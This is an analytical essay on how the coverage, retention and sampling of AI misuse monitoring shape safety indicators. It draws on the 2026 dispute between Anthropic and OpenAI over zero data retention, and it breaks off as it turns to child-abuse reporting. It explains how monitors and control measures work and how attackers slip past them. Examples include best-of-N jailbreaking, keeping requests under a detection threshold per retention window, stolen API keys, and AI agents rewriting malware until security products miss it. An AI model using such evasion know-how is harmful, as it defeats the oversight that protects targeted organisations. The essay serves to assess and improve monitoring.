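# Strategic ignorance in the monitoring of deployed AI systems

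## How a safety indicator depends on how much is watched

Companies that release AI models monitor how people use them by running automated checks on conversations, storing records for a time, having staff read some of what the checks flag, and collecting complaints. Developers, auditors and regulators use the resulting numbers, such as confirmed cases of misuse in a month, as safety indicators, meaning signs of whether a system is still safe. These indicators depend on how much harm there is and on how thoroughly anyone looks for it. A developer that examines fewer conversations will usually count fewer problems, even if its models and users have not changed.

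Strategic ignorance means choosing not to find something out because knowing it would have unwelcome consequences. The phrase comes from sociology, where researchers have applied it to subjects such as drug licensing and halted government inquiries. In AI monitoring, the term makes it easy to confuse whether an indicator fell because a developer monitored less with whether the developer monitored less to make it fall. The first is mostly a matter of arithmetic, but the second is about motive and needs separate evidence.

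### The layers of monitoring

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI systems are usually monitored after release, in layers that work at different speeds. During a conversation, filters and classifiers (models that sort text into categories, such as harmful and harmless) screen what the user types and what the system returns. Slower, heavier classifiers then check whatever these flag. Other monitors periodically search the stored logs in bulk for failures that the real-time layer could not detect. Human staff discard false alerts and decide how serious the rest are. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, makes its real-time classifiers from Claude, by prompting or extra training, and can run several at once, each for one type of harm.

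The slower layers of monitoring clear harmless users as well as catching misuse. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, a classifier that Anthropic uses to find nuclear misuse flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A later step, which reviews several flagged conversations together, identified them as harmless. This step uses hierarchical summarization, in which a model summarises single interactions and then summarises the summaries, so that a person can start from a short overview. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, describes early research on using the technique to monitor traffic in which Claude operates a computer.

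Some problems come to light only because somebody complains. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of production incidents. These incidents include ordinary service faults, so the figure may not carry over to misuse. People probably report misuse less often, since someone who got what they wanted from a model has no reason to complain. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) found only a weak correlation on the image-sharing platform Pinterest between confirmed user reports and the share of views that went to rule-breaking content.

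All of these layers except the complaints need records, and those depend on the channel through which people use a model: a consumer app, the developer's own programming interface (API), a cloud reseller, or the developer's own staff. Several of these parties may hold signs of the same incident. Sidhu and colleagues also compared the published safety frameworks of eleven developers. Six explicitly described monitoring model outputs, and the other five were vague about it. Only Microsoft's and NVIDIA's explicitly covered tracing outputs after they leave the developer's hands. Companies may well do more than they publish.

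### Safety cases and their indicators

In aviation, rail and nuclear power, monitoring results serve as evidence in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. UL 4600, the safety standard for autonomous products published by the American standards body UL, requires a safety case for self-driving vehicles. The argument is structured as a tree, with a claim such as "this vehicle is acceptably safe on these roads" at the top, narrower supporting claims below it, and pieces of evidence at the bottom. For an AI model, the top claim might be that the deployed system gives no serious help to people building weapons. Supporting claims would include that few users get past the classifiers and that monitors soon find those who do.

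Any of these claims may turn out false in use, and UL 4600 relies on safety performance indicators to reveal it. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) defines such an indicator as a measured quantity with a threshold, attached to a particular claim in the safety case. If the quantity crosses the threshold, the claim is false and somebody has to repair the argument. The paper gives the example of a limit of one incident of some type per 100 million kilometres. An engineer cannot tell from a single incident whether the fleet has exceeded that limit, and needs the history of the whole fleet, including how far it drove.

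Collisions are a lagging indicator, since they count harm after the fact, while unexpected activations of a fail-safe are a leading indicator that gives earlier warning. UL 4600 does not accept reliance on lagging indicators alone. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a limitation that is more serious here. A breached threshold means that the claim is false, but an unbreached one does not mean that the claim is true, because the indicator may miss violations. The paper proposes second-order indicators to catch this, such as an alarm for when the whole system suffers a loss and no lower-level indicator had moved.

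Ratiu and colleagues challenge many steps of their own argument, but not the dependability of data collection, which they consider less uncertain than the others. That may be reasonable for a carmaker whose vehicles all send back data. For an AI developer, data collection is the weak point because the developer decides which conversations to examine, how long to keep them and which channels to log, and each decision affects the indicator.

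AI safety cases are still at an early stage in dealing with this. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that its models are incapable of scheming, or covertly working against the people who oversee them. The review notes that even a well-built case "degrades silently" without a mechanism for keeping it valid, and it calls for explicit conditions that would force a reassessment. In its report on its ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic committed to keep monitoring whether the report's key points still held, which it can do only as well as its data allow.

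### The counting formula

Four quantities connect the harm that exists with the harm a developer counts:

expected detections = interactions × prevalence × coverage × sensitivity

Prevalence is the share of interactions that are harmful, whether or not anyone detects them. Coverage is the share of interactions that an automated or human monitor examines. Sensitivity is the chance that a monitor flags a harmful interaction it examines. The developer knows the number of interactions, chooses the coverage and can estimate the sensitivity by testing, but everyone else wants to know the prevalence.

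A service with 10 million conversations a month, of which 1 in 100,000 is harmful, has 100 harmful conversations a month. If the developer examines a random 10% of conversations and its monitor flags half of the harmful ones in that sample, it should find about 100 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 5. If it examines only 1% with the same monitor, it should find 0.5 on average. Each harmful conversation then has a 1 in 200 chance of being detected, so the chance of finding none of the 100 is 0.995 to the power of 100, or 61%.

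| Coverage | Conversations examined | Expected detections | Chance of finding none | Expected detections per million examined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10,000,000 | 50 | practically 0 | 5 |
| 10% | 1,000,000 | 5 | under 1% | 5 |
| 1% | 100,000 | 0.5 | 61% | 5 |

Suppose a safety case includes a claim with a threshold of no more than three confirmed cases a month. With a hundred harmful conversations each month, the developer would breach the threshold in roughly three months out of four at 10% coverage, but less than once in 500 months at 1%. Reducing coverage can also hide an increase in misuse. If misuse grew tenfold while coverage fell from 10% to 1%, the expected number of confirmed cases would stay at five a month.

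Much of this problem goes away if the developer divides the number of detections by the number of conversations it examined. Cutting a random sample doesn't change the expected rate (last column of the table), but it makes the estimate less precise. With 100,000 conversations examined, for example, the measured rate can be zero or ten per million, but nothing in between. Reporting the rate with its margin of error gives readers less information than before, but doesn't mislead them. Readers who see only the count, and don't know that the sample shrank, will probably conclude that misuse has nearly stopped.

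Pinterest's system is a good model of how to measure a rate when violations are rare. Dobi and colleagues draw a fresh random sample of content every day, with a higher chance of selection for items that many people viewed or that a risk model scored as suspicious. They then divide each item's contribution by its chance of selection, so that the deliberate over-sampling does not inflate the estimate, and attach a 95% confidence interval. The method has one strict requirement: every item must have some chance above zero of entering the sample. Their sampling formula contains a small constant just for that. (The company keeps the absolute levels for sensitive policies confidential, so good measurement does not by itself inform the public.)

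False alarms complicate both the count and the rate. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of content breaks a rule and the labelling model wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of all its detections are false. In the example of 10 million conversations, harm is a hundred times rarer. At 10% coverage, the same error rate would produce about 1,000 false detections alongside the five true ones, and human reviewers would have to sort them. If the reviewers got through only a fifth of the queue, the expected number of confirmed cases would fall from five to one. The classifiers would still examine the same share of traffic, so a developer could truthfully report unchanged coverage.

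Sensitivity is harder to measure than coverage because it requires a second, better review of the same conversations. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, carried out such a review for their own company's product, an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. A language model scored every test conversation, so coverage was complete. In one batch of 100, the automated check for failed conversations flagged none, but people who read the same transcripts confirmed 23 distinct defects. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the scoring model wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125. But the automated check responded only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed rules, and nobody had connected it to the notes.

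Statisticians can normally correct a measured rate for a monitor's known errors with the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which subtracts the false-positive rate and divides by sensitivity minus the false-positive rate. Zhang and colleagues point out that this correction breaks down in their case because the check reported nothing and so caught nothing. They tested one small company with machine-generated conversations, and the failures involved, such as a mishandled coffee order, are very different from weapons misuse. Still, the result shows that complete coverage does not guarantee that a monitor will catch problems.

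### Four ways of looking less

The simplest way to watch less is to review a smaller sample. If the sample is random and each harm occurs within a single conversation, the arithmetic above applies and the rate should stay about the same. Neither condition is safe to assume. If reviewers drop one group of customers, the rate shifts depending on how much that group differed from the rest. Some harm also spans several conversations.

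Cross-request misuse becomes visible only when a monitor examines many requests or accounts together. Anthropic gives the examples of state-sponsored espionage, data extortion and best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets through. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) makes a similar argument about long conversations, where each turn can pass inspection even though the conversation as a whole is unsafe.

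Detecting this type of misuse depends heavily on the retention period, which is how long a provider keeps prompts, outputs and logs before deleting them. An operation might spread 20 requests evenly over 30 days, and an analyst or program might need to see ten of them together to recognise it. With 30 days of logs, all 20 are available. With seven days, only four or five are on file at any moment, and the chance of detection falls to zero. Sampling reduced the count in proportion to the number of conversations examined, but here the rate per conversation examined falls too, so dividing by the number examined no longer helps. Random sampling of single conversations has the same effect here, because a 10% sample would pick up about two of the 20. Sampling whole accounts would avoid that. Under zero data retention (ZDR), the provider keeps no prompts or outputs after processing a request, so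 there is nothing to look back over unless somebody else holds the records. Short retention also prevents a provider from rechecking old traffic with a better classifier.

Companies may look at less traffic to protect privacy, either by deleting data or by restricting access to it. Of the reasons for looking less, this is the hardest for outsiders to assess. The concern is real. Sidhu and colleagues note that attackers can recover sensitive information even from pseudonymised or aggregated data, though they accept that collecting less data limits how well an investigator can trace an incident. The traffic left unexamined for privacy belongs to the customers who asked for it, so it is not a random sample, and nobody can tell from the remaining traffic whether those customers behave like everyone else. Some companies restrict access without ruling out all monitoring. Anthropic, for example,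 says that by default none of its staff can read the conversations it retains, which leaves automated analysis possible.

Finally, some channels do not produce the records that monitoring needs. Suppose 8 million of the 10 million conversations go through the developer's own app, with 10% coverage, and 2 million go through a reseller that passes on no logs. If the 100 harmful conversations are spread evenly, 80 are in the app and the developer should find four. If half of the app's misusers then move to the reseller, 40 are left in the app and the developer should find two. Both its count and its rate per conversation examined have halved, although the amount of harm is the same. Pinterest uses its small constant to prevent this, because reweighting the sampled traffic cannot account for traffic that had no chance of selection.

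### Strategic ignorance and its neighbours

In *The logic of strategic ignorance* (2012), the sociologist Linsey McGoey studied how organisations use ignorance, taking as her case Ketek, an antibiotic linked to liver failure that the US Food and Drug Administration had licensed. She found that doctors, regulators and manufacturers often competed to claim they had known least about a drug. Not knowing helped them deny liability after a crisis. In an interview with New Humanist, she defined strategic ignorance as the ability to "exploit the unknowns in any environment" to gain or keep power. She distinguished this from how psychologists and behavioural economists use the term, which is to describe a person's avoidance of uncomfortable facts.

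Her definition is broad enough to cover companies that hide evidence of environmental harm, and they presumably know what they are hiding. A narrower sense is more useful for monitoring, in which an organisation could have found something out but chose not to because the knowledge would have unwelcome consequences, such as a duty to report, a delayed launch or a lost customer. This requires that somebody suspected there was something to find, had a feasible way to look, and would have looked if the answer had been harmless to the organisation.

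Strategic ignorance involves a suspicion about what monitoring would find, and negligence does not. A team that opens a reseller channel and never thinks about logs is careless. *Organised ignorance*, the introduction to a journal issue on the subject, extends the study of ignorance to cases that strategic intentions do not explain. The two are hard to tell apart when an engineer asks about the logs and the manager answers that they will discuss it after the launch. This is negligence if the manager was merely busy and strategic ignorance if he guessed what the logs would contain, but the minutes of the meeting would be the same in both cases.

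A developer that cuts monitoring to save money knows it will see less and accepts this because review is expensive. No developer can have people read everything. A difficult case is a company that cuts human review by 90% in a year when every budget shrinks, but starts with the team that was finding the most misuse per hour of work. A company trying only to save money would have started with the least productive team, though the most productive team may simply have been the most expensive.

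Principled privacy means refusing to look even when the findings would be welcome. Suppose a company keeps transcripts for 30 days to fix bugs and improve its product, and cites privacy when someone proposes running a misuse classifier over them. The company could be sincere even though it already holds and uses the data, because under a long-standing privacy principle, data that people hand over for one purpose should not be used for another. I would want to know whether the company also applies that principle when the other purpose is profitable.

 

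The way to tell is whether the company applies the same principle when the other purpose is profitable.

Direct evidence of motive is a record from the time of the decision: a message or a set of minutes in which the people deciding mention what they expect to find and what it would cost them. Such records rarely surface without a court, a parliament or a departing employee. Circumstantial evidence is easier to get and weaker:

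- Timing counts for something if monitoring shrinks just after detections rise or just before a reporting duty begins, though budgets and laws change on their own schedules too.
- Selectivity counts for more, as when a company stops looking only where the findings were bad, or keeps the same data for commercial uses.
- A refused alternative is perhaps the most telling. If someone offered a cheap method that met the stated objection, such as automated checks that show no transcript to any employee, and the company turned it down without a reason, then the stated objection was probably not the whole story.

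Some conduct is evidence against strategic ignorance. A company that publishes its coverage next to its count, or announces that a change in sampling means this year's figure can't be compared with last year's, gives up most of what it could have gained from ignorance.

Courts face the same problem. According to *The Unknowers* (McGoey, 2019), they have known deliberate ignorance as the "ostrich instruction" since the 1860s. Under this principle, people cannot plead ignorance of their own illegal acts if they took care not to know about them. McGoey cites the conviction of executives at the energy company Enron, whose direct part in the fraud was unclear, but regards it as a fairly isolated success. She also concedes that nobody knows how common strategic ignorance is, because the most successful instances go undetected. That is a fair point about frequency, but applying it to a particular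 company would be dangerous, because it would turn a lack of evidence into a ground for suspicion. If a developer monitored less and there is no evidence of motive, the supportable conclusion is that its indicator measured different things before and after the change.

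## Zero data retention and misuse monitoring for frontier models in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both sell their models to businesses that do not want a supplier to keep their conversations. In 2026 the two companies disagreed about whether a developer can catch serious misuse of its most capable models without keeping conversations. Anthropic decided in June that a developer could not, but by November it had moved most of the way to OpenAI's position. Each change altered which traffic the developers could examine and what they would learn from a flag, so their safety indicators would have changed even if misuse had not.

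### The dispute from June to November

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* took effect on 9 June 2026. It requires Anthropic or its cloud partner to keep every prompt and output from Mythos-class models, the company's most capable line, for 30 days. The class began with Claude Mythos 5, open only to approved partners, and Claude Fable 5, the same underlying model with extra safeguards against cyber and biological misuse, which is on general sale. The change affected organisations with zero data retention (ZDR), whether they bought Claude from Anthropic or through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. To use Fable, they had to turn on retention for the workspace that used it or, on Microsoft's Foundry, open a separate subscription. Consumers saw no difference because Anthropic already kept their conversations, and older models stayed on their existing terms.

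Anthropic let only a small set of approved reviewers open a conversation, through a controlled route, for example after an automated system had flagged it. A log the reviewers could not alter recorded every access. The company deleted everything after 30 days except flagged material and anything the law required it to keep.

Anthropic also expected to lose customers over the rule. In an August risk report, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, it predicted that the rule would be unpopular and would "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow. Most of the objections it then heard were practical. A bank or hospital that takes on another supplier with access to sensitive data has to notify its own customers and rewrite contracts. Many firms also have to follow rules about who may read privileged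 legal material or drug-safety reports, and they wanted any human reader to be one of their own staff.

Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, writes that the policy prompted companies like Microsoft to restrict internal use. The article gives no date, document or named source for this, so the support is thin for a claim about one of Anthropic's distributors. Willing also writes that storing proprietary data violates the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. That claim is too broad, because the GDPR covers personal data and allows companies to store it for a limited time and a stated purpose. Firms may still have decided that complying was too much work.

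OpenAI took the opposite course on 19 August. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) commits the company to keep offering ZDR and previews Private Safety Processing (PSP), a system that looks for patterns across a customer's requests without showing any of them to OpenAI staff. The offer is for eligible business and API customers. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that consumer ChatGPT plans never had ZDR.

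Anthropic answered on 1 September with Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) would let customers keep the monitored data in their own cloud accounts. Until it was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and the new Fable 5.1 with ZDR. Willing's headline has Anthropic dropping the retention requirement, which was true of the interim arrangement but not of EFS. Bloomberg's Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, reported in November that customers must still keep prompts and responses for 30 days, only now on their own cloud services. (The Stack, a technology news site, had written in September that customers would store the data under their own retention policies. Metz's account is later and draws on Jon Turow, who runs safeguards for these models at Anthropic.)

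EFS opened as a public beta on 23 November, twelve weeks after the announcement. It works on Anthropic's own platform, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, and support for Microsoft Foundry is planned. The interim ZDR offer continues, and Anthropic's *Covered Models* extends it to Fable 5.2, which joined the list on 9 November. Anthropic restricts the offer to customers' internal business applications, but lets certain products built on Claude pass it on to their business customers. It reserves the right to withdraw the offer, including in response to misuse.

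OpenAI's system is also in use. The Russian press report *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026) dates the start of the rollout to September. OpenAI's API documentation now lists ZDR with PSP as an option for customers who set up their own storage, and refers readers to an appendix of the technical white paper that the company had promised for that month.

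### Retention periods since 2025

OpenAI keeps API logs for up to 30 days by default, or longer if the law requires it or if it needs them to protect its services or other people. Customers need approval to have their content excluded from these logs. OpenAI can still apply two exceptions to approved customers, but it must notify them in writing. Under Private Retention, it can make a model ineligible for zero data retention for a particular customer and keep that customer's content in encrypted logs on infrastructure it manages, with no human review unless the law requires it. Under Safety Retention, which it may use if it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, staff may read content that classifiers have flagged. For all customers, OpenAI also keeps images for manual review if a scan detects possible child sexual abuse material.

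Under Private Retention, OpenAI does not necessarily keep everything. For two of its main API services, the documentation provides for keeping flagged content and "a sample of requests" for automated review, but does not give the sample size. A sample of individual requests is a poor basis for finding misuse that spans several requests.

The New York Times was suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted evidence of what ChatGPT had produced. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang of the federal court in Manhattan ordered the company to preserve output logs it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered consumer conversations and ordinary API traffic. OpenAI said the order did not affect API customers with zero data retention, since it had no logs of theirs to preserve. OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025.

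For more than four months, OpenAI held far more conversation data than its own policies provided for. It said that it stored the data separately and that only a small legal and security team could access it, to meet legal obligations. Retention therefore grew while misuse monitoring presumably stayed the same. Laws that set minimum periods for keeping logs may not increase monitoring either, because a stored log adds nothing to coverage unless a monitor reads it.

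Anthropic's retention period for its most capable models has changed more often. Customers with zero data retention on earlier models had to accept 30-day retention in June to use Fable 5. Eligible customers could return to zero retention in September, but those that have since joined EFS again have their data kept for 30 days, now in their own storage.

### How the two systems work

Under EFS, a conversation passes through these steps:

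1. A request reaches the model, and real-time classifiers screen it as they do all other traffic.
2. The platform transfers the prompt and the response to storage in the customer's own cloud account, such as Amazon S3, and promptly deletes its temporary copies. The customer encrypts the stored data with its own keys and sets the access rules.
3. Monitoring software scans the stored conversations for patterns across requests. It looks for signs of serious misuse, including attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons capabilities, and for stolen credentials. Turow told Metz that the cloud service runs Anthropic's software for "occasional 15-minute scans".
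4. When the software finds something, it writes a record of the harm category, the status of the case and the identifiers of the flagged transcripts. The record contains no prompts or responses. (Anthropic calls it a "Safety Case". It has nothing to do with the structured argument of the same name.)
5. The customer's security team reads the transcripts, decides what happened and reports back. Anthropic gets an alert and some metadata but cannot open the conversations.

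Abdullahi describes the last two steps in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* and names Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe as companies that evaluated the system in private testing. On Bedrock and Google Cloud, the cloud provider operates the safeguards and the data never leaves its environment, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026).

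Customers choose separately whether to use their own storage, their own encryption keys and fully automated review. One bank might store its own logs but let Anthropic's reviewers read flagged conversations, while another might refuse human review. Anthropic could therefore get different kinds of evidence from two customers using the same model.

PSP resembles EFS. OpenAI's existing checks still look at each request on its own. For ZDR customers, the content then stays on infrastructure the customer controls, where automated systems examine related requests together. OpenAI also described a version in which it stores the content itself, encrypted with keys that only the customer controls. When the system identifies a risk, the customer receives the full alert and OpenAI receives only its category and severity, which it can use to decide on enforcement. Customers who disagree with a decision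 can investigate in their own records and choose whether to share anything in an appeal.

In both designs, software reads the conversations but the developer's staff do not. OpenAI is also testing Private Inference, which would run the model in isolated hardware, with controls that outsiders can check, so that the company could not see a customer's prompts even while the model processes them. This is closer to encrypted messaging, where the provider cannot read the messages it carries, but safety software can run inside the isolated hardware too. Tetali, who leads this work at OpenAI, argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that such infrastructure can improve both safety and privacy, and lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the challenges.

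| Arrangement | Who stores the conversations | Who can read them | What the developer gets after a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day rule | Anthropic or the cloud provider | Automated systems, and approved reviewers in some cases | The conversation |
| Interim ZDR on Fable | Neither Anthropic nor the cloud provider | Classifiers, while the request is running | The result of a check on one request |
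| EFS, with all three options | The customer | Automated systems and the customer's staff | An alert, metadata and whatever the customer reports |
| ZDR with PSP | The customer | Automated systems and the customer's staff | Category and severity |
| OpenAI's Safety Retention | OpenAI, for flagged content | OpenAI's reviewers | The conversation |

### What the developer can still count

For an indicator of confirmed cases, the counting formula must also include the chance that someone confirms a flag and tells the developer. When the developer's own staff read flagged conversations, that chance depends on how many reviewers it employs, while under EFS it depends on how many customers report back.

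Suppose the automated review raises 200 alerts in a month, of which 40 are genuine. If Anthropic's reviewers read all 200 conversations, they record 40 confirmed cases. If customers read them instead and report back on only a quarter of the alerts, Anthropic receives 50 reports. If those alerts are typical, it records ten confirmed cases. The number of confirmed cases has fallen by three quarters without any change in the model, the users or the monitor.

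Anthropic could correct for this by assuming that customers who report outcomes are like those who don't. If ten of the 50 resolved alerts were genuine, it would estimate that 20% of all 200 were, which gives the original 40. But the two groups may differ. A company that discovers a break-in through a stolen key has good reason to ask Anthropic for help, while one that discovers an employee building malware might prefer to deal with it quietly, particularly if it fears losing access to the model. Confirmed cases would then overrepresent outside attackers, and insiders would seem rarer than they are.

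OpenAI's signal doesn't depend on customers' reports, because category and severity arrive automatically. An indicator built on this signal would count alerts, not confirmed cases. In the example, the count would be 200, and if genuine misuse doubled to 80 cases, it would rise only to 240. The count could also change when misuse had not. If OpenAI improved the classifier so that false alarms halved from 160 to 80, the count would fall to 120, which would look like a 40% improvement in safety. Appeals give OpenAI some information about false alarms, but only where it took action and the customer objected.

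The bigger loss is in measuring sensitivity, which takes a second review of the conversations, and under both systems the developer's staff cannot open them. Anthropic also does not use the stored data to train its classifiers, so a missed attack on this traffic will not directly improve the next version. The developer can instead send staged attacks through test accounts and count how many the monitor catches, although that measures only the attacks its staff thought of. A large bank with the transcripts in its own storage could also draw a random sample of unflagged conversations, have its cleared staff read them and report only the number of misses. That would fully meet the privacy objection, but neither company's announcement mentions it.

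A regulated firm that adopts EFS also has to staff the alert queue, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out. A big bank already has a team for this. A smaller firm may let alerts pile up, and Anthropic might have trouble telling an unread alert from one the customer silently dismissed.

### Whether the provider has to hold the data

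Anthropic argued in June that some misuse is visible only across many requests, that finding it requires stored conversations, and that the supplier therefore has to keep them. Later events have tested each of these claims.

Nobody in the dispute denies that some misuse is visible only across requests. OpenAI agreed even though it had a commercial reason not to. Aleah Houze, its head of product policy, gave reporters the example of someone who asks questions that are each ordinary on their own, one about a weakness in a company's software and another, in a separate conversation, about remote access or what security tools can detect.

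Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026. One group of operators, whom Anthropic suspects of belonging to the data-theft collective ShinyHunters, stole AI API keys during break-ins. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. Requests made with a stolen key appear to come from a legitimate customer, and an investigator needs records going back three weeks to reconstruct that much use. In another case, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, the operator's AI agents checked whether security products had detected their malware, then rewrote it until the products no longer detected it. Anthropic found more than 20 organisations among the targets.

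The threat report is weaker evidence for the June rule itself. All of the cyber operations ran on Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, which the rule did not cover. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, and the only misuse case on them was illicit distillation, in which somebody trains another model on Claude's outputs. So the cases show that looking across requests finds misuse, but not that overriding ZDR on Fable found any. Anthropic also chose the cases because they were notable, so they can't be used to estimate how often misuse occurs. A defender of the rule could fairly say that it exists for rare, very damaging attacks, and that a few months without one proves little.

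Anthropic's report found almost no cases on Fable, but Fable 5 came out in June and was on sale for less than a third of the period covered. Anthropic required retention on all Fable traffic during that time, which makes the near-absence of cases more persuasive than it would be for a model with many ZDR customers. Since September, some customers have been using Fable without retention, so a similar result in Anthropic's next report will be weaker evidence of safety unless Anthropic also gives the share of traffic under ZDR.

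Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, notes in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that a system has to remember something to detect behaviour over time. It does not need to store full conversations, though. For example, a running count of each account's refused near-duplicate requests would probably expose best-of-N jailbreaking without any transcripts. But engineers have to choose such signals in advance, and an investigator who later learns of a new method of attack would need stored text to search for earlier uses of it.

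Help Net Security noted that Anthropic called for storing data over a meaningful period but never argued for 30 days in particular, and that it did not disclose how long a window the EFS monitor examines. In a simple model where a monitor needs ten related requests within its window to raise an alert, an attacker who guesses this threshold can safely send nine per window. That allows nine requests a month with a 30-day window, about 39 with a seven-day window, and 270 with a one-day window. Longer retention therefore slows patient attackers but does not stop them.

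Few of the operators in the threat report were that patient. One went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud environment in roughly three hours. Another collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. One or two days of data would have contained plenty of evidence of both attacks. For attacks like these, the frequency of scans matters more than the retention period, because a three-hour break-in would usually be over before the next scan if "occasional" means daily. Thirty days of data helps more with slow espionage and with investigating after a victim complains.

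The weakest part of the June argument was the claim that the supplier has to hold the conversations. Anthropic never fully applied it, since even in June the data of customers on Bedrock and Google Cloud stayed with Amazon and Google. EFS then conceded that customers can hold the data while software does the scanning, which was OpenAI's position in August. The New York Times order adds a reason to prefer that arrangement. A court can order a supplier to preserve whatever it stores, for purposes the customer never agreed to. A customer's own archive is also open to legal demands, but the customer receives the demand and can contest it.

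Customer storage has an advantage over supplier storage when a thief uses a stolen API key. The thief's requests go straight to Anthropic or its cloud partner and may never pass through the victim's own systems. Under plain ZDR, no defender would have a copy. Under EFS, the platform should write the thief's prompts to the victim's storage, where the victim's security staff can read them.

Some difficulties remain. A customer may be the attacker, in which case the detailed alert goes to the attacker. Both developers vet customers for these arrangements and receive a signal of their own, so they could still suspend the account, but without having seen the evidence. A campaign may also spread over several customers. For example, an attacker with keys stolen from five firms would leave only part of the trail in each firm's storage. Anthropic describes EFS as monitoring across accounts, but its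 announcement does not explain whether the software can compare one customer's data with another's. If it cannot, Anthropic would have to notice the link from the alerts alone, and the activity at each firm might be too small to raise one.

Gogia thinks that the architecture is entirely feasible and that verifying it is the hard part. To confirm that a monitor ran on all of a bank's traffic and that the bank kept all of it for 30 days, a regulator would need evidence from the bank, the cloud provider and the developer, rather than from the developer alone, as when the developer holds everything. According to Gogia, the companies disagree about how much raw content a supplier needs in addition to its signals, with Anthropic wanting enough to investigate a case and OpenAI satisfied to hold the alert while the customer holds the case. By November Anthropic had largely accepted OpenAI's approach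 for customers who want it. That approach seems right for routine detection. For the few investigations that matter most, OpenAI's Safety Retention is probably the better model, since it lets staff read flagged content after written notice and leaves other traffic alone.

### Evidence about motive

None of the policies, announcements or press accounts in this dispute shows that either company cut retention to make a safety indicator look better. Anthropic's June rule is evidence of the opposite, since the company chose to see more even though it expected to lose business. OpenAI kept ZDR while building a system to examine traffic that it had previously checked only one request at a time. Both companies built a way to monitor traffic that met the privacy objection.

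Customers' objections are enough to explain Anthropic's retreat. They objected to monitoring itself, because it put confidential material in a supplier's hands, and nothing suggests that anyone at Anthropic feared what the logs would contain. A wish to sell to banks accounts for the timing of the EFS beta, which could look suspicious because, as Metz noted, it opened days after Anthropic's stock-market flotation, the largest in history. The company had already announced the plan on 1 September.

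The twelve weeks before EFS opened are harder to defend. Anthropic had said that it could not detect sophisticated misuse without storing data for a time, and it then let eligible customers use the same class of model with nothing stored. Vetting makes it less likely that such a customer is an attacker, but it does much less to prevent misuse through stolen credentials, which Anthropic had named among its reasons for retention. The company knowingly accepted reduced monitoring for commercial reasons, as a firm does when it cuts review to save money. It did so openly, which counts against a charge of concealment.

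OpenAI has a mixed record of respecting privacy when reading users' conversations would be profitable. International Business Times' *Inside Project Lily* summarises a 404 Media investigation into OpenAI's use of hundreds of contractors to read anonymised excerpts of ChatGPT conversations to improve the chatbot's answers. The setting that made conversations eligible for this review was on by default for Free, Plus and Pro users. So OpenAI has no general rule against people reading conversations. Business customers get privacy because they negotiate for it, which consumers mostly do not do.

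OpenAI appears to be selling confidentiality to customers who insist on it, and the harm to its safety indicators seems to be a side effect. The inconsistency would be damning if OpenAI read business conversations for profit and cited privacy only when someone proposed searching them for misuse. But OpenAI says that it does not train on business data unless the customer opts in, and PSP searches the same traffic for misuse. OpenAI can also monitor the consumer conversations that contractors read, because they are outside ZDR.

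An outsider could judge the size of that side effect from the share of traffic to each company's most capable models that is not monitored across requests. That share would include traffic from Anthropic's interim ZDR customers and from OpenAI's ZDR customers who have not yet adopted PSP. Neither company's announcements include this figure.

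## Apple, Meta and the number of child abuse reports

Outsiders can only guess how much OpenAI and Anthropic miss because they protect users' privacy. Public records are better for an older problem, child sexual abuse material (CSAM) on American internet platforms. The platforms all report it to one organisation, which publishes a count for each company. Apple and Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, have both made privacy choices that limit what they can find, and lawsuits have made public some of what their staff wrote about this.

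### Who has to report and who has to search

Since 1998, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a private non-profit, has run the CyberTipline, which takes reports of suspected child sexual exploitation from the public and online platforms. Federal law requires American platforms to report child sexual abuse material once they become aware of it, but not to search for it. NCMEC's *2023 CyberTipline Reports by Electronic Service Providers (ESP)* (2024) notes that the law does not prescribe what a report must contain. The REPORT Act of 2024 extended the reporting duty to child sex trafficking and online enticement, in which an adult approaches a child online for sexual purposes, but left searching voluntary.

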